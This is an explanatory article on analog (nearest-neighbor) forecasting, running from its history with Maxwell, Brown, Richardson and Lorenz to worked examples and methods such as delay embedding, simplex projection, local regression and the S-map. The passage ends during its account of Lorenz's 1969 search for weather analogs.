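# Analog and nearest-neighbor forecasting: how past situations are matched to the present, and when the match is close enough

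## What an analog forecast is

Analog forecasting predicts what a system will do next by searching its past for moments that resemble the present and assuming that something similar to what followed them will follow now. Weather forecasters worked this way from memory and files of old maps long before they had computers, and the meteorologist Edward Lorenz gave the idea its mathematical form in 1969. Statisticians call the same procedure nearest-neighbor forecasting. The method needs no theory of why the system behaves as it does, which makes it attractive where none exists.

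### The procedure

An analog forecast takes five steps.

1. **Describe the present.** The forecaster writes the situation down as a list of numbers, called a *state*. For the weather this might be the air pressure at fifty stations this morning. The present state, for which one wants a forecast, is the *target state*.
2. **Search the library.** The *library* is the record of past states in order of time. A formula called the *distance* turns the differences between the target state and a past state into a single number, small when the two are alike.
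3. **Pick the nearest states.** The past states at the smallest distances are the *analogs*, or *neighbors*, of the target state.
4. **Read off their successors.** The *successor* of an analog is the state that came after it by the length of the forecast. For a forecast of tomorrow, it is the state one day after the analog.
5. **Combine the successors.** The usual choice is an average, and that average is the forecast.

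Cecconi, Cencini and colleagues (2012), in *The prediction of future from the past*, write the simplest version, with a single analog, in one line. Number the states in order, from $x_1$ up to the present state $x_M$. Find an earlier state $x_k$ whose distance from $x_M$ is no larger than some small threshold $\epsilon$. The forecast for $T$ steps ahead is then

$$\hat{x}_{M+T} = x_{k+T},$$

or in words, whatever came $T$ steps after the analog. They attach one condition, that the analog must not lie just before the present. This morning's weather nearly always resembles last night's, but only because little time has passed, and the weather that followed last night's is the weather the forecaster is already looking at.

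Several analogs give more information than one because their successors will differ, and how much they differ roughly indicates how uncertain the forecast is. Platzer and Chapron (2025), in *The Effects of Unresolved Scales on Analogue Forecasting Ensembles*, used 50 neighbors for each forecast, weighted their successors equally, and kept the whole set to represent the possible outcomes.

### A forecast by hand

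Take ten noon temperatures, invented for the purpose, in degrees Celsius:

12, 15, 19, 16, 11, 13, 18, 17, 12, 14

We want to forecast day 11. The state is two numbers, yesterday's temperature and today's, so that a day in a warming spell does not match a day in a cooling one. The target state is (12, 14). The distance between two states is the sum of the differences between their corresponding temperatures, ignoring signs. Excluding the pair for days 8 and 9, which shares a day with the target state, leaves seven candidates.

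| Days | State | Distance from (12, 14) | Successor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | (12, 15) | 0 + 1 = 1 | 19 |
| 2–3 | (15, 19) | 3 + 5 = 8 | 16 |
| 3–4 | (19, 16) | 7 + 2 = 9 | 11 |
| 4–5 | (16, 11) | 4 + 3 = 7 | 13 |
| 5–6 | (11, 13) | 1 + 1 = 2 | 18 |
| 6–7 | (13, 18) | 1 + 4 = 5 | 17 |
| 7–8 | (18, 17) | 6 + 3 = 9 | 12 |

The two nearest neighbors are (12, 15) and (11, 13). Their successors are 19 and 18, so the forecast for day 11 is their average, 18.5 degrees. The calculation uses only temperatures, not sunshine, wind or any other cause of warmth. The forecast is for another jump because the temperature jumped on both earlier occasions when it had climbed a little from a low point.

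Whether 18.5 is a good forecast depends on how it compares with simpler forecasts that need no matching. Forecasters use two such baselines. *Persistence* predicts no change, which here gives 14, today's temperature. *Climatology* predicts the long-run average, which here gives 14.7, the mean of the ten readings. If the temperature on day 11 is 17 degrees, the analog forecast misses by 1.5, climatology by 2.3 and persistence by 3. If it is 15, both baselines do better than the analogs. Because results vary from day to day, a fair test compares average errors over many forecasts, and an analog method that beats neither baseline on that test has gained nothing useful from its library. Persistence tends to be the harder baseline to beat over short intervals, when little has had time to change, and climatology over long ones, when present conditions have lost most of their influence.

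### One operation, several libraries

The method has different names in different fields, but the procedure varies little. Platzer and Chapron define analogs as the nearest neighbors of a system's state, and they note that machine-learning researchers call the target a query. The library searched depends on the field. A meteorologist may search decades of observations or one long computer simulation of the atmosphere, which is easier to extend. A statistician with a single series of prices or river levels searches earlier stretches of the same series, as in the example above.

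In case-based forecasting, the library is a collection of separate episodes, such as past wars for predicting how a present one will end, or past product launches for predicting a new product's sales. The forecaster often judges similarity by eye instead of computing a distance, and may have a dozen cases where a meteorologist has thousands. The forecaster still describes the present case, looks for similar past ones and bases the forecast on their outcomes.

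### Like antecedents, like consequents

The physicist James Clerk Maxwell gave a clear early answer to why the past should be any guide at all in a talk to a Cambridge discussion club in February 1873. His *Essay for the Eranus Club on Science and Free Will* compares two principles. One is that the same antecedents always have the same consequents. Maxwell thought nobody could deny this, but that it was of little use because the same antecedents never come together twice. He added that the exact date and place of an event might be among its antecedents, "in which case experience would go for nothing."

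Cecconi and colleagues point out that a deterministic system, one whose present state fixes its future, would repeat itself forever if it returned exactly to an earlier state. Forecasting it would then be trivial. The systems people want to forecast do not repeat exactly, so in practice every analog is approximate.

Analog forecasting therefore rests on the other principle, "that from like antecedents follow like consequents." Maxwell said this principle is not always true. It holds where a small difference in the present leads only to a small difference later, a condition he called stable, and he gave the larger motions of the solar system as an example. It fails where an imperceptible difference now produces a large one in a finite time. His examples of such unstable conditions include a rock loosened by frost on a mountainside and the spark that sets a forest alight. He expected such cases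 to multiply very fast as the number of variables grows. But he thought the unstable points were isolated, so prediction would often work between them, even for human beings, at least in crowds or where a person's character is settled.

Twentieth-century scientists found instability in much simpler systems than Maxwell's remark about variables would suggest. *Chaos in the Atmosphere* (2024), a history from the American Institute of Physics, reports that in the 1950s and 1960s researchers working with fairly simple physical and computer models found systems that could lurch in unexpected ways. This behavior is called *chaos*. A chaotic system follows fixed rules with no element of chance, yet any small difference between two of its states grows roughly exponentially until the two have nothing in common. Similar states therefore lead to similar outcomes only for a while.

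### From remembered maps to equations

Weather forecasters had been relying on Maxwell's second principle for decades. *A Proposed Classification and Index of Weather Maps* (Brown, 1901) describes a library of maps built to apply it. W. V. Brown, a volunteer observer for the United States Weather Bureau, had saved the daily maps from the Indianapolis office since August 1894. He had nearly 2,200 of them, filed so that maps with the same arrangement of high and low pressure were together. He found that when an arrangement recurred, the maps of the following days also tended to resemble each other, sometimes for three or four days.

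His most striking case was the pair of cold waves that ruined the orange groves of Florida in the winter of 1894–95. He laid the maps from 24 December in a row, put the maps from 6 February underneath, and the two rows matched through five consecutive days. Anyone who had the December maps to hand on 7 February, he wrote, would have known that the great freeze was about to happen again. (Platzer and Chapron credit Lorenz with coining the term "analogue"; Brown was already writing of "the analogous map" here.)

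This evidence is only suggestive. Brown says his three illustrations came from the first five or six types of map he had studied, and that he did not choose them as the best. He does not say how many times a matching map was followed by different weather. E. B. Garriott, a professor of meteorology whose article follows Brown's in the same issue of the *Monthly Weather Review*, reports that forecasters often saw this happen with similar-looking maps. According to Garriott, the Weather Bureau had for years told its forecasters to study the maps of the same months in earlier years, but they kept most of what they learned in memory. He proposed matching several days of development instead of a single map, and claimed that such a match made forecasts safe for several days ahead.

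Practice had not changed much by the First World War. Lynch (2006), in *Weather Prediction by Numerical Process*, describes a forecaster who worked from experience, memory of similar patterns and various rules of thumb. The forecaster also relied on knowledge of the normal climate and assumed that whatever had been happening would continue for a while. Those last two habits closely resemble the baselines above.

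The British mathematician Lewis Fry Richardson wanted to replace analog forecasting with calculation. His *Weather Prediction by Numerical Process* (1922) begins with the London forecasters' latest tool, an index of weather maps by Colonel E. Gold, which let them find earlier maps that resembled the present one. The past of the atmosphere served them, he wrote, as "a full-scale working model of its present self." He granted that nothing could be more practical and that the method avoided a great deal of arithmetic. But he contrasted it with the *Nautical Almanac*, the published tables of the positions of the sun, moon and planets, which is extremely accurate although a given arrangement of the heavens never occurs twice. Astronomers calculate these positions from the equations of motion instead of looking for an earlier night with the same sky. Richardson therefore questioned why anyone should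 expect a catalog of past weather to contain today's map. Forecasts for the British Isles reached about three days ahead at best, which he took as proof that similar weather situations soon diverge.

The comparison with astronomy shows that a system can be predictable without ever repeating, but it doesn't show that near-repetition is useless. The tides suggest that it can be useful. Cecconi and colleagues recount that Laplace worked out the equations of the tides, but that even powerful computers cannot use them directly for forecasting because the conditions at the boundaries of the water are so poorly known and hard to handle. Yet by the first half of the nineteenth century, people could compile good tide tables for any place with a record of past tides. Lord Kelvin and George Darwin later did this by fitting ten or twenty regular oscillations to the local record. Their method is curve-fitting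 rather than a search for analogs, but it also bases its forecast on the past behavior of the water at that spot.

Richardson spent several months working alone on a six-hour trial forecast for an area near Munich, according to NASA Earth Observatory's *Weather Forecasting Through the Ages*. Lynch writes that the pressure change he calculated was about a hundred times too large. Richardson had calculated how fast the pressure was changing at one instant and multiplied that rate by six hours, but at that instant, fast waves in his data that were irrelevant to the weather swamped the slow change he was trying to predict. Predicting the tide from how fast a single wave rises on a beach would similarly give a height of several miles.

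Richardson's approach was still sound. In 1950, a team led by Jule Charney produced the first successful computer forecasts, using a simplified equation that leaves out those fast waves. ThatsMaths' *A Prescient Vision of Modern Weather Forecasting* (2022) estimates that the useful range of forecasts has grown by about a day per decade since then. Richardson's approach worked for weather because physicists already knew the equations of the atmosphere. Where nobody knows the equations, the record of the past may be all forecasters have.

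### Three questions

When Richardson blamed the three-day limit on the failure of approximate repetition, he did not distinguish between two problems. A forecast from an old map can go wrong on the third day because the map never resembled today's very closely, or because the two matched very well but the weather that followed them diverged. Cecconi and colleagues treat these problems separately, and a user of the method has to do the same.

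A search always returns a nearest neighbor, since some state in the library has to be the nearest, but it may still be a poor match. A forecaster therefore first has to check whether the match is close. Lorenz doubted that the recorded history of the atmosphere held any truly good analogs, and the chance of finding one falls steeply as the number of independent features grows.

Even a close match stays close for only a limited time. Cecconi and colleagues count a forecast as acceptable until its error exceeds a tolerance, which depends on what the forecast is for. Chaos shortens that time, as does anything the forecaster failed to measure. Platzer and Chapron point out that two states can agree in every recorded number and still develop differently, because the record leaves out small-scale motions that affect what happens next.

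The successor of a past situation is a useful forecast only if the system that produced the library still follows the same rules. Meteorologists partly allow for this by restricting the search, typically to within two months of the same time of year, according to Platzer and Chapron. But restricting by season helps only with changes that repeat every year. If the climate has warmed since the old maps were made, or a market has acquired new regulations since the old prices were recorded, the date has become one of Maxwell's antecedents, the conditions that determine what follows, and even a perfect match in the library can have the wrong successor.

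## The algorithm: describing the state, measuring similarity, combining neighbors

How close two situations are depends on the variables used to describe them and the measure of distance. Forecasters who record different variables, or the same variables in different units, can find different nearest neighbors in the same set of past situations and so make different forecasts. Forecasters can also combine the same neighbors in several ways, and the choice of method sometimes matters more than the quality of the match.

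### Describing the state

The simplest description of a state is a list of everything measured at one moment. Adding variables lowers the risk of missing something that affects the future, but each one gives two states another way to differ, so good matches become rarer. Many of the variables in a long list are redundant. For example, a weather map may include the pressure at a thousand points, but the pressure at neighboring points rises and falls together.

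Meteorologists remove this redundancy with *empirical orthogonal functions* (EOFs), which statisticians call principal component analysis. They subtract the average map from every map in the library and look for the spatial pattern that accounts for the largest share of the remaining variance. They then look for a second pattern, at right angles to the first, that accounts for as much as possible of what is left, and so on. With $\bar{x}$ for the average map and $e_1, e_2, \dots$ for the patterns, each map is approximately

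$$x \approx \bar{x} + c_1 e_1 + c_2 e_2 + \dots + c_m e_m.$$

The coefficient $c_j$ measures how strongly pattern $j$ is present on that day. The list $(c_1, \dots, c_m)$, perhaps ten or twenty numbers long, replaces the thousand pressures as the state. *Probability distributions for analog-to-target distances* (Platzer, Yiou and colleagues, 2021) reports that forecasters now usually reduce the dimension as far as they can before they search.

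Compressing the maps with EOFs can discard information that matters for the forecast, because EOFs rank patterns by how much they vary rather than by how much they affect what happens next. A weak pattern that grows quickly may fall below the cutoff, and the algorithm will then treat two maps that differ only in that pattern as identical.

### Delay embedding

Often the forecaster has the opposite problem and has measured only one variable. Chang, Ushio and Hsieh (2017), in *Empirical dynamic modeling for beginners*, give the example of a lake or sea where the number of zooplankton depends on the phytoplankton they eat and the fish that eat them, but where people have counted only the zooplankton. *Delay embedding* builds a state from successive values of that one series:

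$$\mathbf{x}_t = (x_t,\; x_{t-\tau},\; x_{t-2\tau},\; \dots,\; x_{t-(E-1)\tau}).$$

Here $E$ is the number of values and $\tau$ is the time between consecutive values. The pair of noon temperatures in the worked example above was a delay embedding with $E = 2$ and $\tau$ equal to one day.

Past values of one variable can stand in for variables nobody measured. For example, a single photograph of a pendulum at its lowest point does not show which way it is swinging, but adding a second photograph taken moments later gives both direction and speed. In the same way, a recent sequence of zooplankton counts contains some information about the fish and the phytoplankton.

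The mathematician Floris Takens turned this idea into a theorem in 1981. Suppose a deterministic system settles onto a set of states, called its *attractor*, of dimension $D$. Then almost any single measured variable is enough to reconstruct the attractor, provided that the forecaster uses enough lagged values. *Forecasting unprecedented ecological fluctuations* (2020) gives the condition as

$$E \geq 2D + 1.$$

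Reconstructing the attractor means that different states of the real system produce different delay vectors, and that neighboring delay vectors come from neighboring states. Analog forecasting needs the second property. A closed loop, for which $D = 1$, shows where the number $2D + 1$ comes from. A loop drawn on paper may cross itself, and at the crossing two different states look the same. In three dimensions, which is $2 \times 1 + 1$, a small nudge can remove the crossing by lifting one strand over the other.

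The theorem assumes exact measurements and sets no limit on how much data the reconstruction needs. Hsieh, Anderson and Sugihara (2008), in *Extending Nonlinear Analysis to Short Ecological Time Series*, warn that reconstruction can need a lot of data, especially when the underlying dimension is high. *LETS Forecast* (2025) states the practical assumption that the recorded delay vectors cover the attractor well enough for the nearest one to correspond to a similar underlying state. Even with $E \geq 2D+1$, a series of forty annual counts may contain no useful neighbor.

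Forecasters rarely know $D$, so they choose $E$ by trial. Chang and colleagues describe the usual test, in which the forecaster splits the series in half, uses the first half as the library and forecasts the second half with $E = 1$, $E = 2$, and so on. The best $E$ gives the forecasts that correlate most strongly with what happened, or that have the smallest average error. For a short series, the forecaster can leave out one point at a time and predict it from the rest.

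The best number of lags is often small. For a simulated community of five competing species, Hsieh and colleagues found that four lagged values predicted best, although the system has five variables and random noise. Chang and colleagues found that two were best for the logistic map, a one-line equation that produces chaos, and seven for *red noise*, a random series in which each value retains part of the previous one. A clear best $E$ therefore does not prove that a deterministic system produced the data.

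Extra lags can make matching harder without improving the forecast. In *Analog-Based Forecasting of Turbulent Velocity*, Frogé, Granero-Belinchón and colleagues (2024) forecast the speed of turbulent air in a wind tunnel from 3, 10 or 50 past readings. The longer histories did no better than three readings, even when the researchers also increased the number of neighbors. They think this is partly because matching is harder in more dimensions and partly because three successive readings already capture most of the dynamics.

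The spacing $\tau$ matters when measurements are frequent. Readings one second apart are nearly equal, so a list of them adds little to a single reading except measurement error. If the readings are too far apart, chaos leaves them unrelated. A common compromise is to set $\tau$ near the first time shift at which the *autocorrelation*, the correlation between a series and a shifted copy of itself, falls to zero. Paparella, Provenzale and colleagues (1997), in *Local random analogue prediction of nonlinear processes*, applied this rule to 800 brightness readings of a quasar, which gave them two values 74 readings apart. Forecasters can also try several spacings and compare the errors, as they do for $E$.

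### Measuring distance

The most common distance is the *Euclidean* one, the straight-line distance of ordinary geometry. For a target state $x$ and a past state $a$, each with $n$ variables, it is

$$d(x, a) = \sqrt{(x_1 - a_1)^2 + \dots + (x_n - a_n)^2}.$$

Squaring makes one large difference count for more than several small ones. The sum of absolute differences in the temperature example treated them alike.

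Neither formula accounts for units, which can change the answer. Suppose today's temperature is 14 °C, the pressure is 1010 hectopascals, and the library holds two past days.

| | Temperature | Pressure | Distance with pressure in hectopascals | Distance with pressure in kilopascals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day A | 15 °C | 1016 hPa | 6.1 | 1.2 |
| Day B | 18 °C | 1011 hPa | 4.1 | 4.0 |

Day B is nearer when pressure is in hectopascals. One kilopascal is ten hectopascals, so switching to kilopascals divides every pressure difference by ten and makes day A nearer by a wide margin, even though the weather on the three days is the same in both columns.

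The usual remedy is a *weighted* distance, which multiplies each squared difference by a weight $w_j$:

$$d_w(x, a) = \sqrt{w_1 (x_1 - a_1)^2 + \dots + w_n (x_n - a_n)^2}.$$

Setting $w_j = 1/s_j^2$, where $s_j$ is the standard deviation of variable $j$ in the library, makes the distance independent of the units. If temperature typically varies by 4 degrees and pressure by 8 hectopascals, day A lies at a distance of 0.79 and day B at 1.01. However, a variable with no effect on tomorrow's weather still influences the distance as much as one that determines it. A forecaster who knows which variables matter can raise their weights, and some methods learn the weights from past forecast errors.

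Forecasts also depend on what is subtracted from the data before matching. Frogé and colleagues removed the average of each short sequence, so that two sequences matched if they rose and fell alike, even at different flow speeds. This gave their lowest errors, though only slightly lower than matching the raw values. Hsieh and colleagues recommend replacing each value with its change since the previous one and then putting all series on a common scale, because they wanted to combine records of abundant and rare fish species in one library. Such transformations help when the level of a series doesn't affect what comes next, but do harm when it does, as it would for a fish population near the limit of its food supply.

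### Neighbors that are too close in time

A test on old data has to leave out states from just after the target as well as those from just before it. Suppose a researcher tests the method by forecasting 11 March from 10 March but leaves the rest of March in the library. The search may well pick 11 March as the nearest neighbor. Its successor, 12 March, resembles 11 March because they are a day apart, so the forecast looks excellent. But a forecaster working on 10 March would not have had data from either day. Frogé and colleagues avoided this problem by taking their whole library from a stretch of the recording that ended before the test period.

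The analogs can also be too close to one another in time. In an hourly record, the twenty nearest neighbors may all come from two afternoons, and their successors are then closer to two independent pieces of evidence than to twenty. Frogé and colleagues barred overlapping analogs for this reason, and Paparella and colleagues suggest giving less weight to neighbors that are close together in time.

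The same correction applies to the size of the library. Platzer and Chapron assume that atmospheric patterns about two days apart are independent. Under that assumption, a four-month season of hourly maps holds nearly 2,900 entries but only about 60 independent states.

### From one successor to a weighted average

The simplest forecast is whatever followed the single nearest analog. Because it really happened, its parts are consistent with each other, so a weather map copied from the past has winds that match its pressures. But the forecast also copies every chance detail of that one occasion.

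A forecaster can copy either the analog's successor or the *change* that led to it. If the analog went from 15 to 19 degrees and today is at 14, the first method predicts 19 and the second predicts $14 + 4 = 18$. Over a very short interval, the second method makes more sense because it starts from the present value instead of the analog's. Over a longer interval, the second method keeps the initial mismatch in the forecast after that mismatch has stopped mattering.

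Averaging the successors of $k$ neighbors removes some of the accidents:

$$\hat{x} = \frac{1}{k}\left(s_1 + s_2 + \dots + s_k\right),$$

where $s_i$ is the successor of the $i$-th nearest analog. A plain average treats the fortieth neighbor like the first. A distance-weighted average gives closer neighbors more influence, and Frogé and colleagues use weights that fall exponentially with distance:

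$$\hat{x} = \sum_{i=1}^{k} w_i s_i, \qquad w_i = \frac{e^{-d_i/\lambda}}{\sum_j e^{-d_j/\lambda}}.$$

The scale $\lambda$ is the median distance of the $k$ neighbors. It is smaller where the library is dense, so the formula penalizes a given distance more heavily there than where the library is sparse.

*Simplex projection*, which Sugihara and May (1990) introduced in *Nonlinear forecasting as a way of distinguishing chaos from measurement error*, applies this idea to delay vectors and fixes the number of neighbors at $E + 1$. This is the smallest number of points that can enclose another point in $E$ dimensions. The shape they form is called a *simplex*, which is a triangle in two dimensions and a triangular pyramid in three. The forecaster finds the $E + 1$ nearest delay vectors, follows each one forward by the length of the forecast, and takes a weighted average of where they end up. The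 weights are again exponential, with the mean distance of the neighbors as the scale, according to *Empirical dynamic modelling and enhanced causal analysis of short-length Culex abundance timeseries* (2024). The nearest $E + 1$ vectors may not surround the target. At the edge of the library, for example, they may all lie on one side of it.

*Explaining empirical dynamic modelling using verbal, graphical and mathematical approaches* (2024) works through a case with $E = 2$. The target is the state at time 39, and its three nearest neighbors are the states at times 43, 11 and 98. Their similarity isn't visible in a plot of the series against time. The forecast for time 40 is the weighted average of the values at times 44, 12 and 99.

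An average is the right forecast for minimizing the typical squared error, but it may describe something that never happens. If half the successors are floods and half are droughts, their average is a normal year. Over long intervals, the average of many successors settles near a constant, while the real system keeps fluctuating. To generate realistic sequences, for instance to fill gaps in astronomical records, Paparella and colleagues picked one of the nearest neighbors at random, favoring closer ones, and repeated the step from the resulting state. The series they generated had a range of values and rhythms similar to those of the original data, which repeated averaging could not have produced. However, such a series would usually predict any particular future value less accurately than an average would.

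### Local linear regression

All these averages ignore information that the forecaster already has. If every analog is slightly warmer than today, and the record shows that warmer starts led to warmer outcomes, then the average successor is probably too warm. *Local linear regression* corrects for this. It fits a straight-line relation between the analogs and their successors and reads off the value at the target:

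$$\hat{x} = \bar{s} + S\,(x - \bar{a}).$$

Here $\bar{a}$ is the average of the analogs, $\bar{s}$ is the average of their successors, and $S$ is the fitted table of slopes. The second term is the correction for the gap between the analogs and the target. With $S = 0$ the formula reduces to averaging the successors, and with $S$ equal to the identity it adds the average past change to the present state. (A constructed analog, a weighted combination of past states built to match the target, also turns out to be a form of linear regression.)

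Platzer, Yiou and colleagues (2020), in *Using local dynamics to explain analog forecasting of chaotic systems*, worked out how much the correction gains. Imagine the unknown rule that carries a state forward by the length of the forecast. Near the target, its *Jacobian* $J$ records how much each variable of the future state changes for a small change in each variable of the present state. If an analog $a$ has the successor $s$, and the target $x$ will really be followed by $x'$, then for small differences

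$$s - x' \approx \delta + J\,(a - x).$$

The term $J(a - x)$ is the initial mismatch after the system has stretched or shrunk it. The term $\delta$ is the error that arises when the library comes from a system with slightly different rules. Taking averages over the analogs gives the error of each method:

| Method | Leading error |
|---|---|
| Average of successors | $\delta + J(\bar{a} - x)$ |
| Present state plus average change | $\delta + (J - I)(\bar{a} - x)$ |
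| Local linear regression | $\delta$ + terms of second order |

If differences in a single variable triple over the forecast interval ($J = 3$) and the analogs are on average 0.2 too high, then with $\delta = 0$ the average of the successors is off by about 0.6, and adding the average change to the present value gives a forecast that is off by about 0.4. Regression removes almost all of this error, because regressing successors on analogs estimates a slope close to 3 and subtracts $3 \times 0.2$. The remaining error comes from the curvature of the rule. Halving the distance to the analogs would halve the error of either average, but would reduce the error after regression to about a quarter.

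The regression slopes $S$ thus estimate the Jacobian, which physicists call the local linearized dynamics. Nearest-neighbor forecasting began as a way to forecast without the equations of motion, but with enough good neighbors it recovers a linear approximation to them near the present state.

A regression needs at least as many neighbors as the state has variables, and Platzer and colleagues also show that it becomes erratic when it has barely enough. They tested this on a simulated system of eight variables arranged in a ring, with only nine analogs per forecast. In one example, the typical error in the estimated Jacobian was 2.66. Compressing the nine analogs with EOFs, and keeping enough patterns for 95 percent of their variance, reduced the error to 0.19. Forecasting each variable from only itself and the two variables on either side reduced it to about 0.10. The researchers could restrict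 the variables this way because they knew from the equations which ones act directly on which.

More analogs do not always solve the problem, because the regression can estimate the dynamics only in directions in which the system has varied. In Lorenz's three-variable model of convection, the states lie on an attractor of dimension about 2.06, so close neighbors form an almost flat sheet. The library then contains hardly any evidence about how a state off the sheet would evolve, and the regression cannot estimate slopes in the direction perpendicular to it. This need not make the forecast worse, because the target lies on the same sheet.

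These results come from noise-free simulations in which the library and the target obeyed the same equations. The wind-tunnel data of Frogé and colleagues are a harder test because they contain real turbulence. On those data, both versions of regression still far outperformed the weighted average, and they also beat persistence. However, all three methods forecast only one reading ahead, at 25,000 readings a second, and a straight-line approximation is most likely to hold over such a short interval.

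### The S-map

Local regression needs a boundary between neighbors and the rest of the library. George Sugihara's *S-map*, from *Nonlinear Forecasting for the Classification of Natural Time Series* (1994), replaces the boundary with a dial. The name is short for "sequentially locally weighted global linear map". For every forecast it fits a new linear regression to the whole library, and each past state gets the weight

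$$w(d) = e^{-\theta d / \bar{d}},$$

where $d$ is its distance from the target and $\bar{d}$ is an average distance that sets the scale. *Control of complex systems with generalized embedding and empirical dynamic modeling* (2024) sets the procedure out in four steps: compute the distances, turn them into weights, solve a weighted least-squares problem for the slopes, and apply those slopes to the target.

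The parameter $\theta$ controls how local the fit is. At $\theta = 0$ every past state counts equally, and the S-map is an ordinary linear model with the same slopes everywhere. As $\theta$ rises, distant states lose influence and the slopes differ more from one region to another. Forecasters choose $\theta$ by the same out-of-sample test as $E$, which they typically fix first using simplex projection.

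The best $\theta$ can also be used to test whether the system is nonlinear, meaning that its variables affect each other differently in different states. Chang and colleagues found that $\theta = 0$ was best for red noise, while the logistic map was most predictable at $\theta = 2$. But a library that mixes different types of series can make linear processes look nonlinear. When Hsieh and colleagues joined several series from one linear process to several from another, the S-map forecast best at $\theta = 2$, because giving more weight to nearby states also gave more weight to series of the same type as the target. They recommend checking that the result holds when the library and the test set each contain only one type of series.

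The ten invented noon temperatures show how far apart the combination rules can land. The target is again (12, 14), now with Euclidean distances.

| Rule | Number of past states | Forecast for day 11 |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest analog | 1 | 19.0 |
| Plain average | 2 | 18.5 |
| Distance-weighted average | 2 | 18.6 |
| Simplex projection | 3 | 18.4 |
| Local linear regression | 3 | 22.0 |
| S-map, $\theta = 0$ | 7 | 17.8 |
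| S-map, $\theta = 2$ | 7 | 18.0 |
| Plain average | 7 | 15.1 |

Most of the forecasts lie within about a degree of each other, but the regression on three neighbors gives 22 degrees, hotter than any day on record. It estimates two slopes and a constant from only three successors, so it fits them exactly, including their noise. An average of the successors can't produce such an extreme forecast because it always lies within their range. The S-map fits the same three numbers to seven successors, and its forecast is unremarkable.

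### How many neighbors to use

A forecast from only a few neighbors depends heavily on chance events in those cases, so a slightly different library would give a different answer. Statisticians call this sensitivity *variance*. Adding neighbors averages out the chance events but brings in states that resemble the target less, which introduces an error called *bias*. In the table, averaging all seven past states gives 15.1 degrees, close to the long-run average of 14.7, because the forecast then makes almost no use of the present state.

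How fast the matches deteriorate depends on the system's effective dimension $d$, the number of independent directions in which its states vary. In their study of distances, Platzer and colleagues (2021) show that the $k$-th nearest analog in a library of $L$ independent states lies at a typical distance of about

$$r_k \approx \left(\frac{k}{L}\right)^{1/d}$$

in suitable units. For $d = 2$, the fortieth neighbor is about 4.5 times as far away as the second. For $d = 15$, it is only about 22 percent farther. In a simple system, therefore, a forecaster should use few neighbors, and the researchers expect that the 40 neighbors often used for Lorenz's three-variable model are too many. In a complicated system, the fortieth neighbor is hardly worse than the second, mainly because the second is already far away.

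Suppose that a forecaster with 10,000 independent states can find one acceptably close analog in a ten-dimensional description. By the same formula, finding 40 analogs within the same distance would require simplifying the description to about six dimensions.

The right $k$ also depends on the combination rule. In the wind-tunnel experiment, the error of the weighted average rose as $k$ increased, while the error of the regressions fell and then leveled off. Frogé and colleagues chose 70 neighbors. Regression can use neighbors that are farther away because it corrects for their positions, and it needs more neighbors to estimate its slopes. Any method can use more neighbors as the library grows, as long as they make up a shrinking fraction of it.

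A forecaster can fix a maximum distance instead of $k$ and use every state within that distance. The number of analogs then varies from one forecast to the next and may be zero. This is inconvenient for anyone who has to issue a forecast every day, but it lets the forecaster see poor matches that would go unnoticed with a fixed $k$. Paparella and colleagues used a check of this kind in their simulations, going back five steps and trying again whenever the nearest neighbor was farther away than half the width of the data set.

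### From spread to probability

The successors can also show the range of possible outcomes and how likely each one is. If it rained after 15 of 50 equally weighted analogs, the forecast probability of rain is 30 percent. If the weights are unequal, the forecaster adds up the weights of the analogs that were followed by rain. In a regression forecast, the spread comes from the *residuals*, the differences between the successors and the fitted line. The forecaster adds each residual to the central forecast to get a set of possible outcomes.

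The spread of the successors is informative because it depends on the present state. The same dynamics that will push the target's possible futures apart have already pushed the successors apart. In the example with $J = 3$, the successors have three times the standard deviation of the analogs, while in a calmer region with $J = 1$ the two standard deviations are equal. Frogé and colleagues found this pattern in the wind tunnel, where the variance of the forecast jumped during the sudden bursts of turbulence in which the forecasts were also least accurate.

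At short range, however, the spread of the successors is usually too wide. The analogs start from different states rather than from the single target state, so part of the spread reflects only the imperfect matching. Platzer and Chapron measured this effect in a version of Lorenz's convection model with random noise in place of the small-scale motions that forecasters can't observe. They compared the spread of 50 successors with the spread of 50 simulations that all started from the exact target state and differed only in the noise. Translated into atmospheric terms, a one-day forecast typically needed about 20 years of data to get the average right and about 120 years to get the spread right. The excess spread faded only after about four days, when the noise had pushed the simulations as far apart as the successors. Using fewer neighbors would help little in the real atmosphere, since in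 10 or 20 dimensions the nearest few analogs are almost as far from the target as the rest.

A spread that is too narrow is more dangerous and can arise in several ways. Twenty neighbors from the same two afternoons will agree more closely than twenty independent ones would. The regression on three temperatures has no residuals, so its forecast of 22 degrees would appear certain. In sparse parts of the library, the analogs may all lie on the side of the target nearer to ordinary conditions. Platzer and Chapron found that the average successor was then biased toward the system's long-run average, so the successors may cluster around the wrong value.

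Adjusting $k$ or the weights cannot reveal the error $\delta$ caused by a change in the rules. To a first approximation, this error shifts every successor by the same amount. The whole forecast moves without widening, so fifty analogs from before the change can agree closely and all be wrong.

Forecasters can detect some of these faults by taking each past state in turn, using the rest of the library to forecast what followed it, and counting how often the outcome falls within the predicted range. If a nominal 90 percent range contains only 70 percent of the outcomes, they can widen it. Platzer and Chapron recommend this kind of leave-one-out procedure for estimating uncertainty. The results apply to new forecasts only while the system still behaves as it did when the library was recorded.

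## Lorenz's search for analogs and the growth of differences

Edward Lorenz searched the weather record for analogs to learn how far ahead any method could forecast the weather, rather than to make forecasts from them. If two days from different years have similar weather, a researcher can treat one as the true state of the atmosphere and the other as a slightly inaccurate measurement of it. The rate at which the two then diverge is the rate at which a forecast starting with that error would go wrong, even with perfect equations.

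Computer models offered an easier way to measure this. A modeler runs the same model twice from slightly different starting states and watches the runs separate. In *A study of the predictability of a 28-variable atmospheric model*, Lorenz (1965) had already done this and found that errors the size of ordinary observational errors became intolerable after a few days to a few weeks, depending on the circulation pattern. But such experiments may reveal more about the model than about the atmosphere. Two real days include motions of every size, whereas the models of the time calculated only large-scale ones. The models therefore might not show properly how errors in small motions spread to larger ones, as Dockery (1972) explains in *An Analytic Study of the Predictability of the Flow in a Dish-Pan*, a master's thesis that Lorenz supervised at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology.

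### Five years of maps

Lorenz published the search in *Atmospheric Predictability as Revealed by Naturally Occurring Analogues* (1969). He used twice-daily maps of the Northern Hemisphere from 1963 to 1967. At each of 1,003 grid points, the maps gave the heights at which air pressure falls to 850, 500 and 200 hectopascals, so each state was a list of about 3,000 numbers. He measured the distance between two states as a weighted root-mean-square difference in these heights. He compared each state with those from other years that fell within a month of the same calendar date, which gave more than 400,000 pairs.

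Lorenz found many mediocre analogs but no truly good ones. According to Dockery, even the closest pair differed by more than half the average difference. Lorenz estimated that finding a pair that differed by only half the average would take 140 years of data.

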